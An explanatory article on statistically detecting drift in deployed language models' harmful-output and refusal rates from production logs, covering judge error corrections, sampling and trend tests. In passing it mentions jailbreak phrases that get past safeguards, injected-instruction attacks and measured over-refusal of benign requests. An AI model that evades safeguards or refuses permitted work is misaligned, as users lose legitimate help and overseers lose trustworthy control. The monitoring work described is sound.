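# Detecting drift in the safety metrics of deployed language models from production logs

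## What is being watched, and what can make it change

Detecting drift in a deployed language model means measuring how it behaves with real users each day and using statistics to decide whether that behaviour has changed. Language models are the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company deploys one when it lets customers use it, and the production logs record what those customers typed and how the model responded. Companies also test their models before release, mostly on prompts they pick themselves, while the logs show what happens after release. From the logs, a company can estimate how often its service gives harmful responses and how often it declines to help, and plot both rates by day.

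Monitored rates are hard to interpret because they move all the time. Some of the movement is chance, and some occurs because users have begun to ask for different things, engineers have altered the model, or someone has changed how the rate is measured. Drift is a lasting change in a monitored rate, gradual or sudden, whatever its cause. Distinguishing drift from chance is a statistical problem, and finding its cause is a separate and often harder one.

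### From one turn to an alarm

An invented example is a general-purpose chat assistant whose operator samples 10,000 turns a day, where a turn is one user message and the model's response. A user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child. The assistant answers, and the serving software logs the message, the response, the time and the model version. That night, a program draws the day's sample at random, including this turn. A judge, which may be a small classifier or a second language model with written instructions, labels each sampled turn as harmful, refused or neither. It labels this one as neither. The program then counts the labels. On a typical day, the sample contains about 200 refused turns and 2 harmful ones, which are rates of 2% and 20 per 100,000.

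Two new points go on the dashboard. A statistical test compares the most recent days (the window) with an earlier period or rate that the operator has chosen as normal (the baseline). If the difference exceeds a threshold, someone on call gets an alarm.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the measuring half of such a pipeline at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled turns uniformly, had an OpenAI model grade the final response, and reported rates per 100,000 assistant turns in 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the rates of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 (unsafe help with self-harm) to 110.2 (sexual content), so the invented service's rate of 20 is comparable to that of one such category. Their sample was larger, at about 700,000 conversations over two weeks in March 2026. It excluded business customers, employees,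 temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic.

Social media companies measure a similar number. At Pinterest, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), it is the fraction of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. A language model labels a daily random sample there too, and the company checks those labels against a set of items whose labels it trusts.

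### Two rates without a good direction

The harmful-output rate is the share of sampled turns in which the response breaks a stated content or conduct policy. The refusal rate is the share in which the model declines the request, whether or not it should have.

That last clause makes the refusal rate ambiguous. A fall from 2% to 1.5% could mean that the model has stopped turning away nurses who ask about lethal doses, which would be an improvement because over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a common complaint. The same fall could also mean that a safeguard has failed and the model now helps poisoners.

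Laboratory tests can measure answers to harmful prompts separately from refusals of benign ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an evaluation of a filter called Jev, uses 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled benign, and reports the share of harmful prompts that were answered and the share of benign prompts that were not. Both shares should be low. Live users don't label their messages, so production logs don't show how many prompts were harmful or benign, which are the denominators needed to calculate these shares. An answer to a harmful prompt also shows only that the prompt was not refused, and someone still has to read the answer to find out whether it did any harm.

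Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a safeguard wrapped around a Haiku model cut the success rate of injected instructions (commands that an attacker hides in material the model reads) from 14.0% to zero, but refusals of benign tasks rose from 42.3% to 61.5%.

The harmful-output rate is also hard to interpret, although less harm is better than more. A service that refused every request would have a harmful-output rate of zero. The rate also falls when people who want harmful material stop using the service, and it rises when the company tightens its policy, because responses that were previously acceptable now count as harmful.

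### Share times rate

Sort the day's turns into kinds of request, so that every turn belongs to exactly one kind. Write $w_{k,t}$ for the share of traffic that kind $k$ has on day $t$, and $r_{k,t}$ for the model's rate (of refusals, say, or of harmful responses) within that kind. The true overall rate is then

$$R_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, r_{k,t}.$$

The dashboard shows this sum through the judge's errors. If the judge has sensitivity $s$ (the share of truly harmful responses it flags) and specificity $c$ (the share of harmless ones it passes), and both are the same for every kind, the expected observed rate is

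$$O_t = s\,R_t + (1-c)(1-R_t),$$

and the same formula holds for refusals. None of this is a theory about users or models. It is bookkeeping, and it holds for any service on any day. The shares $w$ make up the request mix and belong to the users, the rates $r$ belong to the model, and $s$ and $c$ belong to the judge.

Here, "the model" means the whole deployed system, including its safety layers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that their production rates describe this whole system, and the same is true of any rate computed from logs. A new filter or a reworded system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) can therefore change $r$, just as new weights can.

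For the invented service, a crude division into three kinds gives these figures:

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Refused within the kind | Adds to refusal rate | Harmful per 100,000 within the kind | Adds to harmful-output rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Sensitive but legitimate (medicine, law, security) | 9% | 10% | 0.90% | 80 | 7.2 |
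| Seeking disallowed content | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 1,100 | 11.0 |
| All | 100% | | 2.00% | | 20.0 |

The last kind of request makes up 1% of turns but produces a third of the refusals and more than half of the harmful outputs. Suppose its share grows to 2% at the expense of everyday requests. Even though the model treats every kind of request exactly as before, the refusal rate rises to about 2.65%, or 265 refusals a day instead of 200, and the harmful-output rate rises to 31 per 100,000.

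A change in the model could produce the same 265 refusals, if the mix of requests stayed the same and the model began to refuse 1.2% of everyday requests instead of 0.5%. So could a change in the judge alone, if a revised judge mistook about one in 150 ordinary answers for a refusal. The operator can't distinguish these three causes from the total. The rate of harmful outputs helps a little, because the change in the mix raises it and the other two changes need not. But the increase is only from two turns a day to three, and the operator would need roughly two weeks of data to see it.

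Changes can also cancel each other out. Suppose half of the people who seek disallowed content leave the invented service while the model becomes twice as likely to give harmful responses to those who stay. The harmful-output rate remains at 20 per 100,000. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the related point that, for models that predict diagnoses and risks, an average can mask a decline in one group of patients.

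OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real but harmless case that involved both a change of mix and a change of model. ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Users could choose among several personalities for the assistant, and the one named "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in all other traffic. When OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, the overall rate for the model then in use fell because a small share of traffic with a very high rate had gone. The rate rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, this time because of training. Someone who saw only the overall rate could not have told that the fall and the rise had different causes.

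OpenAI could look inside its own training data, but often nobody can determine why a metric changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude that risk distorting a user's beliefs or value judgments, or leading the user to act against their own values. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, especially after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out at about that time and are an obvious possible cause. The study seems right not to attribute the rise to them from data of this kind. It notes that the people who send feedback may have changed, and so may users' trust in the assistant.

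OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons as things that can change the shares. At least one of these is usually under way at any large service.

### Trends, steps and bursts

A trend is a gradual movement in one direction. If the invented service's daily count of refusals rises by one each day, its refusal rate goes from 2% to 2.6% in two months, and no single day looks odd. A step is a jump to a new level that then persists, such as 200 refusals on Monday and 265 a day from Tuesday onwards, after an edit to the system prompt. A burst is a temporary rise. For example, someone posts a phrase that gets past the safeguards, hundreds of people try it over a weekend, the company blocks it, and by Wednesday the metric has returned to its earlier level.

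Trends and steps are drift, but a burst is not, because it does not last. A burst may well be an incident that needs immediate attention, though, and on its second day it looks exactly like a step.

### Being wrong in two ways

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the test may reject. For the invented service, the null hypothesis is that the underlying refusal rate equals the baseline and today's count differs only by chance. With 10,000 sampled turns and a true refusal rate of 2%, the daily count has a standard deviation of 14, so anything from about 172 to 228 refusals is unremarkable, but 265 would be unusual.

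Harmful outputs are much harder to monitor because they average only two a day. At that rate, chance alone produces a day with none about once a week and a day with six or more about once in 60 days. An alarm set to go off at six would therefore go off about six times a year even if nothing had changed. An alarm is called false when the change it is meant to detect has not happened.

If the true rate doubles to 40 per 100,000, the daily average rises to four, but the count reaches six on only about one day in five. The detection delay, the time between the change and the alarm, averages nearly five days, and in 18% of cases there is no alarm for a whole week. If the operator stops looking after that week, they miss the change. Raising the threshold to eight reduces false alarms to about one in two and a half years but increases the average delay to almost 20 days. More data or a better test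 can improve the trade-off between false alarms and delay, but can't eliminate it.

All these figures rest on two assumptions. One is independence, which means that, for a known rate, the outcome of one observation doesn't change the chance of the next. Coin tosses are independent, but logged turns often aren't. If a customer's script sends hundreds of thousands of near-identical requests, the sample will contain many of them, and the model will tend to treat them alike. Refusals then arrive in clumps, and a day with 265 of them is less surprising than the calculation suggests.

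The other assumption, stationarity, is that without drift, the process producing the data keeps the same statistical properties over time. Weekends alone can violate this assumption if students and office workers ask for different things. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates at OpenAI and found that they typically varied more during the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the categories that moved most. OpenAI was also editing system prompts during those weeks, so the variation cannot be attributed to users alone. The finding is still a problem for anyone who treats the weeks before a launch as a steady baseline. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when users adapt to the model and companies keep updating it.

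### What practitioners told NIST

Companies publish little about how they monitor their models. The broadest survey of the difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, issued in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers that had appeared by June 2025 and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The report gives the total as "over 250", but these figures add up to 216.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from near-verbatim notes, which they sorted into themes along with excerpts from the papers. The report lists what practitioners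 find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many companies have each problem or how severe it is.

The catalogue lists drift as a known obstacle. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when monitoring and intervention follow each other more closely. This matters because every fix disturbs the data series in which the next change has to be detected. Rao and colleagues also found no settled way to establish a baseline, or to decide how far a system may move from it before someone acts.

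Too little research reportedly exists on the feedback loop in which users respond to a model and its makers respond to users. Workshop participants asked how to document the ways people change their behaviour as they use these systems. Questions about human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that practitioners were encountering problems researchers had not yet studied much.

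Two further obstacles arise before any statistical analysis. The first is missing ground truth, the trustworthy labels needed to check a judge. The literature describes these labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The second is fragmented logging, because a large service runs on many separate components whose records are hard to collect in one place. If the invented service logged its filter's blocks separately from its model's answers, a refusal rate computed from the answer log alone would omit every request the filter blocked.

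## Turning logs into a daily rate

### Whose conversations count

A company can measure only the conversations that it still has and is allowed to read. For instance, before OpenAI uses production examples to evaluate its GPT-Live voice models, it checks whether the user gave permission, deleted the data or opted out, and it takes steps to remove personal information. A daily rate computed from such examples describes only the conversations that pass these checks.

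If a share $a$ of turns is readable, the rate for the whole service is

$$R_{\text{all}} = a\,R_{\text{readable}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{unreadable}},$$

and the logs give only $R_{\text{readable}}$. Suppose 80% of the invented service's turns are readable, with 20 harmful per 100,000, while the remaining 20% have a rate of 60. The whole service then has a rate of 28, and no analysis of the readable logs can recover it.

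A constant gap of this kind would matter little for detecting drift, but the gap can change. Suppose the company redesigns its privacy menu, and half the people who seek disallowed content opt out. With the request mix given earlier for the invented service, the measured rate falls from 20 to just under 15 per 100,000, although every user gets the same answers as before. The readable share of traffic, which the operator can measure without reading any requests, falls by only half a percentage point.

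Deletion adds a bias that grows as logs age. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 turns are harmful, and within a month users delete 10% of all turns but 30% of the harmful ones, perhaps out of embarrassment. That leaves 90,000 turns, 14 of them harmful, or 15.6 per 100,000. An operator who compares last night's logs with what remains of last month's would see a rise from 15.6 to 20 even though the true rate had not changed. Sampling each day's logs after the same delay and saving the counts avoids this false rise.

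### Turns, conversations or users

The measured rate depends on whether we sample turns, conversations or users, even when the traffic is identical. Suppose 90% of the invented service's conversations have 2 turns and 10% have 18, so that short and long conversations each supply half of all turns. Suppose the harmful-output rate is 10 per 100,000 turns in short conversations and 30 in long ones. Sampling turns uniformly gives a rate of 20 per 100,000. Picking conversations at random and labelling one turn from each gives 12, because 90% of the conversations picked are short. The share of conversations with at least one harmful turn could be as high as 72 per 100,000, since the average conversation has 3.6 turns.

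For drift in how a model responds, the turn is the natural unit, because each response counts once. Rates per user are better for estimating how many people a problem affects, but they depend on how much people use the service. If everyone sends 50 messages a week and harmful responses occur independently at 20 per 100,000, about 1% of users receive one in a week. At 100 messages a week, about 2% do, although the model is no worse. In practice, harmful responses tend to cluster among a few users, which lowers these shares and makes the usual error margins too narrow. Measuring a rate per user also requires reading everything a sampled user wrote in the period.

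OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates in both units:

| Possible sign in what the user writes | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates measure distress among users, not bad responses. The user figure is three to seven times the message figure, but the two figures in the middle row also differ in what they count. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. The units are easy to confuse. A news article on the announcement, heise's *ChatGPT*, treated the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and multiplied it by 800 million weekly users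 to get 1.2 million conversations. The result is actually 1.2 million users, who may have had many more conversations than that.

Even when the operator samples single turns, the judge usually needs the earlier turns as context. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages that look ordinary on their own. Williams and colleagues kept the whole conversation up to each sampled user message.

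### How many turns to take

If the judge makes no mistakes and turns are independent, the standard error of a rate $R$ estimated from $n$ turns, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{nR}}.$$

To get this down to 10%, the invented service needs 4,900 turns (half a day's sample) for its refusal rate and 500,000 turns (50 days' sample) for its harmful-output rate. Precision for the harmful-output rate depends far more on the number of harmful turns in the sample than on the total number of turns. Williams and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of about 700,000 turns, any new misbehaviour occurring in at least 2.86 per 100,000 turns would have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. They assumed that their audit would then notice it.

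An operator can also sample more heavily where harm is more common. If a lightweight program sorts all traffic into kinds of request, the operator can sample each kind separately, estimate its harmful-output rate $\hat r_k$, and combine the estimates as $\sum_k w_k \hat r_k$, where $w_k$ is that kind's share of traffic. The most efficient allocation samples turns from each kind in proportion to $w_k\sqrt{r_k}$. For the invented service, that means drawing about 14% of the sample from the 1% of traffic that seeks disallowed content. A sample of 10,000 turns then estimates the overall rate as precisely as 34,000 turns sampled uniformly. The shares have to be current, because old ones would hide a change in the request mix.

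### What the judge's mistakes add

A perfect judge would flag 2 harmful turns a day at the invented service. Suppose the real judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Of every 100,000 turns, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,980 harmless turns, or about 100. The observed rate, $O = sR + (1-c)(1-R)$ as introduced earlier, is therefore about 116 flags per 100,000 turns, and about 86% of those flags are wrong.

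If the judge's specificity falls to 99.85%, the judge flags 166 turns per 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model becomes twice as harmful and the judge stays the same, the flagged rate rises only to 132 per 100,000. A drop of 0.05 percentage points in specificity therefore raises the flagged rate about three times as much as a doubling of the harm.

A drop in the judge's specificity affects the measured refusal rate much less because refusals are common. If the true rate is 2%, a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 2.00% of turns as refusals, since its missed refusals and false flags nearly cancel. The same drop in specificity would raise that to only 2.05%.

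OpenAI compares its measurements to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, which is also one in 10,000. A detector with a specificity of 99.99% would flag that many messages even if no user had shown any such sign. OpenAI gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector, and calls the figures its current best estimates.

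The flagged rate is an upper limit on the rate of false flags. Williams and colleagues' grader labelled 3.7 turns per 100,000 as unsafe help with self-harm, so its specificity for that category was at least about 99.996%, allowing for sampling error. That is far better than the invented judge's specificity, but we still don't know how many of the 3.7 were correctly flagged.

### Correcting the flagged rate

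If $s$ and $c$ are known, the operator can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat R_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat O + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it has their names. For the invented service it subtracts the 100 expected false flags from 116, divides by 0.799, and returns 20. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges, with $s$ and $c$ estimated from turns that people have also labelled. If $m_1$ of those turns are harmful and $m_0$ harmless, the variance is approximately

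$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{RG}}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{O(1-O)}{n} + (1-R)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + R^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the uncertainty in the day's flags, and the others come from uncertainty in the judge's specificity and sensitivity. Even if both were known exactly, the invented service's corrected daily rate would have a standard error of 43 per 100,000, compared with 14 with a perfect judge. On more than a quarter of days, the judge flags nine turns or fewer, which makes the corrected rate negative. Averaging over four weeks reduces the standard error to 8.

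Having to estimate the specificity adds more uncertainty to the daily rate. With 10,000 harmless turns labelled by people, the specificity estimate alone contributes a standard error of 40 per 100,000, and reducing that to 5 would take more than 600,000 labels. Sensitivity matters much less here, since 50 harmful examples are enough to keep its contribution below 2. If an operator reuses the same labels every day, the error is also the same every day, so it shifts the whole series up or down but mostly leaves changes over time intact. That is tolerable for detecting drift but not for reporting how much harm there is.

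Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. The simulated rates ranged from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, so the result is little evidence that the intervals are accurate at 20 per 100,000, where normal approximations are least reliable.

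Prediction-powered estimation avoids modelling the two error rates. The operator averages the judge's labels over all sampled turns and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random subsample of $m$ turns:

$$\hat R_{\text{PP}} = \hat O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{labelled}}(Y_j - \hat Y_j).$$

Here $\hat O$ is the share of all sampled turns that the judge flags. For a single turn, $\hat Y$ is 1 if the judge flags it, and $Y$ is 1 if a person finds it harmful. On average the difference removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance when the two sets of turns are separate:

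$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{PP}}) = \frac{O(1-O)}{n} + \frac{(1-R)(1-c) + R(1-s) - (R-O)^2}{m}.$$

In large samples, the prediction-powered estimate provably has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate if the human-labelled turns are a random draw from the same traffic. Neither method is much use for the invented service on an ordinary budget. With 1,000 human labels a day, the prediction-powered estimate has a standard error of 107 per 100,000 turns. Counting the harmful turns among those 1,000 without using the judge has a standard error of only 45, because the judge's false flags add more noise than its labels remove.

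Chen and colleagues describe a tuned version that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance. For the invented service the best weight is about 0.13, and the standard error falls to 42, hardly better than with no judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

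What helps with rare events is to spend the human labels unevenly. The invented judge flags about 12 turns a day, so a person can read all of them and confirm the one or two that are harmful. If specificity slips to 99.85%, the reviewer reads 17 turns and confirms as many as before. The operator also needs a random sample of unflagged turns to find what the judge misses, and can combine the two by giving each labelled turn a weight of one over its chance $\pi_i$ of being chosen for review:

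$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i + \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{Y_i-\hat Y_i}{\pi_i}\right].$$

This corrects for false flags with little effort, but measuring missed harm still takes a lot of work. The hypothetical judge misses 4 harmful turns per 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than that, people would have to read about 75,000 unflagged turns and find no harmful ones.

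### How wrong judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. One judge was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short written instruction. Gao reports precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful) and sensitivity, from which the specificity follows:

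| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 99% |

The general-purpose models were old and small by 2026 standards, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their low sensitivities are weak evidence about the best current judges. The table is more useful for showing how low precision can fall when harmful turns are rare. About 45% of these responses were harmful. With the same error rates at 20 harmful turns per 100,000, the HarmBench classifier would flag 16% of all traffic, and only about one flag in 800 would be correct. It would probably do better on real traffic, because a recipe or a cover letter is easier to recognize as harmless than a borderline answer to a harmful request, but this means its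 specificity depends on the mix of requests.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 multi-turn conversations, the automated pass-or-fail gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Correction was impossible because, with $\hat O = 0$, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is $c-1$, which is zero or negative, so the estimate can't be positive whatever the true rate is. If the gate never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

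The underlying judge did notice problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. Its scoring sheet had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents ended up under brand voice. Nobody had connected the scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A script generated the conversations and over-represented difficult cases, so the share of missed defects may differ for real customers. Still, if a dashboard metric stays at zero, someone should check that its inputs are connected before treating the result as good news.

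Human labels have errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The clinicians who rated mental-health responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. For rare harms, false positives are the greater worry, because a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand adds as many of them as the hypothetical judge. Positive labels are so few that having a second person check each one takes little work.

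### Why a correction stops working

Suppose the invented operator measured everything once, when the true rate was 20, and keeps using the results. The Rogan-Gladen formula then assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% for ever, and the prediction-powered estimate always subtracts 96 per 100,000. The table gives the expected results, per 100,000 turns, after various changes:

| What has changed | True rate | Flagged rate | Old Rogan-Gladen correction | Old prediction-powered correction |
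|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 116 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm rises tenfold | 200 | 260 | 200 | 164 |
| Specificity slips to 99.85% | 20 | 166 | 83 | 70 |
| Sensitivity halves to 40% | 20 | 108 | 10 | 12 |

When only the rate of harmful responses changes, the Rogan-Gladen correction still works but the prediction-powered one doesn't, because the average difference between human and judge labels depends on that rate. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the judge to treat harmful and harmless responses exactly as it did when the labels were collected. If the judge's specificity falls, both corrections fail and exaggerate the change. For example, the flagged rate can rise by 43% while the Rogan-Gladen estimate more than quadruples.

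A judge's specificity can fall when the mix of requests changes, even if the judge itself stays the same. Suppose our hypothetical judge wrongly flags 0.02% of everyday turns, 0.5% of turns on medicine, law and security, and 3.7% of turns that seek disallowed content. With the usual request mix, it wrongly flags 0.1% of turns overall, so its specificity is 99.9%. If the share of questions about medicine, law and security doubles to 18%, specificity falls to 99.86%. The true harmful-output rate also rises, from 20 to 27 per 100,000 turns, but a correction that still assumes 99.9% specificity gives 81.

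A new model can have the same effect. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges mark answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Judge quality, measured as $s+c-1$, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. On mathematics the gap was smaller, and the interval included zero. In one comparison, using a single calibration for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. The judges were marking answers right or wrong, which is a different task from spotting harm, but an operator who calibrates a judge on one model version still has little reason to assume that the calibration holds for the next.

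Judge drift, a change in the judge's own error rates, also happens when a supplier updates the model behind it or someone edits its instructions. An operator can detect this with a frozen check set, a fixed collection of turns with trusted labels. The operator runs the judge on the set regularly and compares its verdicts on each turn across runs. With 10,000 harmless turns in the set, the slip to 99.85% would raise the number of false flags from 10 to 15. Since the turns never change, the new flags must come from the judge. If the judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs, the operator first needs several runs to measure its normal variation.

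The frozen set can't show the effect of more medical questions, because its mix of requests stays the same. To measure that effect, the operator needs fresh labels from people who read the current flags and a new random sample of unflagged turns every week or so. If results on the frozen set are steady while the fresh labels show more false flags, the requests or the model's responses have changed and the judge probably has not. Fresh labels correct the average level under any of these changes, but with the wide error margins calculated above. The operator can also use them in tests that run continuously.

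A deliberate change of judge calls for an overlap of a few weeks in which both the old and new judges label the same logs. The new judge also relabels whatever logs remain from the baseline period. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on one of OpenAI's evaluations because the graders had changed since the company first published the scores.

### One update, several improvements

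OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also reported that an update to GPT-5 had improved responses to users with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. In production traffic, responses that fell short of the desired behaviour were 65% less frequent than with the August version. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations scored by an automated grader, such responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. Clinicians who reviewed challenging conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o.

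The 65% and nine-tenths figures could both be correct. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new evaluations around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on these evaluations do not represent average production traffic. A test set chosen for the old model's failures tends to overstate how much its replacement has improved.

OpenAI also expects its estimates to change as it refines its taxonomies, the detailed guides that define what counts as a sign of distress or a bad response. If a guide changes mid-series, the rate can jump that day even if nothing else has changed, so an operator should store the versions of the policy, judge and sampling rule with every daily count.

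## Testing for a trend with regression on a sliding window

To find out whether a daily rate is rising or falling, an operator can fit a straight line to the last few weeks of it and ask whether chance could have produced the slope. Every day, the operator does the following:

1. Take the last $n$ daily rates, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, oldest first.
2. Fit a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.
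3. Divide the slope of the line by its standard error.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance in 5% of windows when there is no trend.
5. The next day, drop the oldest rate, add the newest and repeat.

The slope, with $\bar t = (n+1)/2$ for the middle of the window and $\bar y$ for the average rate, is

$$b = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(t-\bar t)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(t-\bar t)^2}.$$

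Because the days are evenly spaced, the denominator equals $n(n^2-1)/12$, and the standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}(b) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one day's rate around the line. If the judge makes no mistakes, the operator can calculate it as $\sqrt{R(1-R)/N}$ for a rate $R$ and $N$ sampled turns a day. The operator can instead estimate it from the scatter of the points around the line. This accounts for noise beyond sampling error but requires a slightly higher threshold (2.06 for a 28-day window).

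### What the formula assumes

Anyone can compute a slope from any series. The standard error and the 5% are right only if all of the following hold:

- The true rate is constant, or changes by the same amount every day.
- Each day's error is independent of the other days' errors. If $\sigma$ comes from the sampling formula, the turns within a day must be independent too.
- The daily rates scatter equally widely throughout the window.
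- The errors are roughly normal, or there are enough days and counts for the slope to be.
- No day is missing.
- The sampling rule, the policy and the judge stay the same.
- The operator chose the window length and the threshold before looking at the data.

The 5% also applies only to a single window, so an operator who runs the test every day will eventually raise a false alarm.

The assumption of independence causes serious problems in practice. In *Testing for trends in online experiments*, Haulk, Richardson and Soriano (2026) describe a version of the test that Google runs more than 10,000 times a day. For each day of a YouTube experiment, they estimate how much a change to the service altered some measure of use, then fit a line to those daily effects. To check the standard errors, they took 1,000 two-week experiments in which both groups of users got the same service, so the true trend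 was zero. The ordinary standard error of the slope was 43% too large. After an adjustment for differences between groups of users, it was 21% too small, and false alarms were about twice as common as intended. Google now estimates the standard error by leaving out one large group of users at a time.

A change in the classification of causes of death affects US death statistics much as a change of judge affects a safety metric. *National Center for Health Statistics Guidelines for Analysis of Trends* (Ingram, Malec and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual remedy, which is to classify the same deaths under both systems, as one would score the same outputs with both judges, and then rescale the older figures by the ratio of the two counts. It also warns against choosing the start and end of a period for the result they give. A sliding window removes some of that temptation, unless someone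 tries several window lengths and reports only the one that gave the result they wanted.

### Four weeks at the invented service

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the invented service uses a 28-day window. For refusals, $\sigma$ is 0.14 percentage points, so the slope has a standard error of $0.14 \times 0.0234 = 0.0033$ points a day.

How large must a real trend be for the test to catch it? The estimated slope varies around the true one, so a true slope of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross the threshold only half the time. To cross it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true slope must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. That makes 2.80 standard errors, or 0.0092 points a day. Over the 27 days from the first point to the last, the smallest rise the test finds with 80% power is

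$$2.80 \times 0.14 \times 0.0234 \times 27 \approx 0.25 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This corresponds to an increase from 200 to 225 refusals a day. The trend in the earlier example, an increase of one refusal a day, would just about qualify.

For harmful outputs, $\sigma$ is 14 per 100,000, and the same calculation gives a rise of 25 per 100,000, which is more than the average rate of 20. This is optimistic because it assumes that the scatter doesn't grow with the rate. If it does, a rate that starts the window at 20 would have to climb to about 54.

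This calculation also assumes a perfect judge. With the invented judge from the previous section, the corrected daily rate has a standard error of 43 per 100,000, and the smallest detectable rise is 76. If people read every flagged turn and count only the confirmed ones, the smallest detectable rise falls back to about 28.

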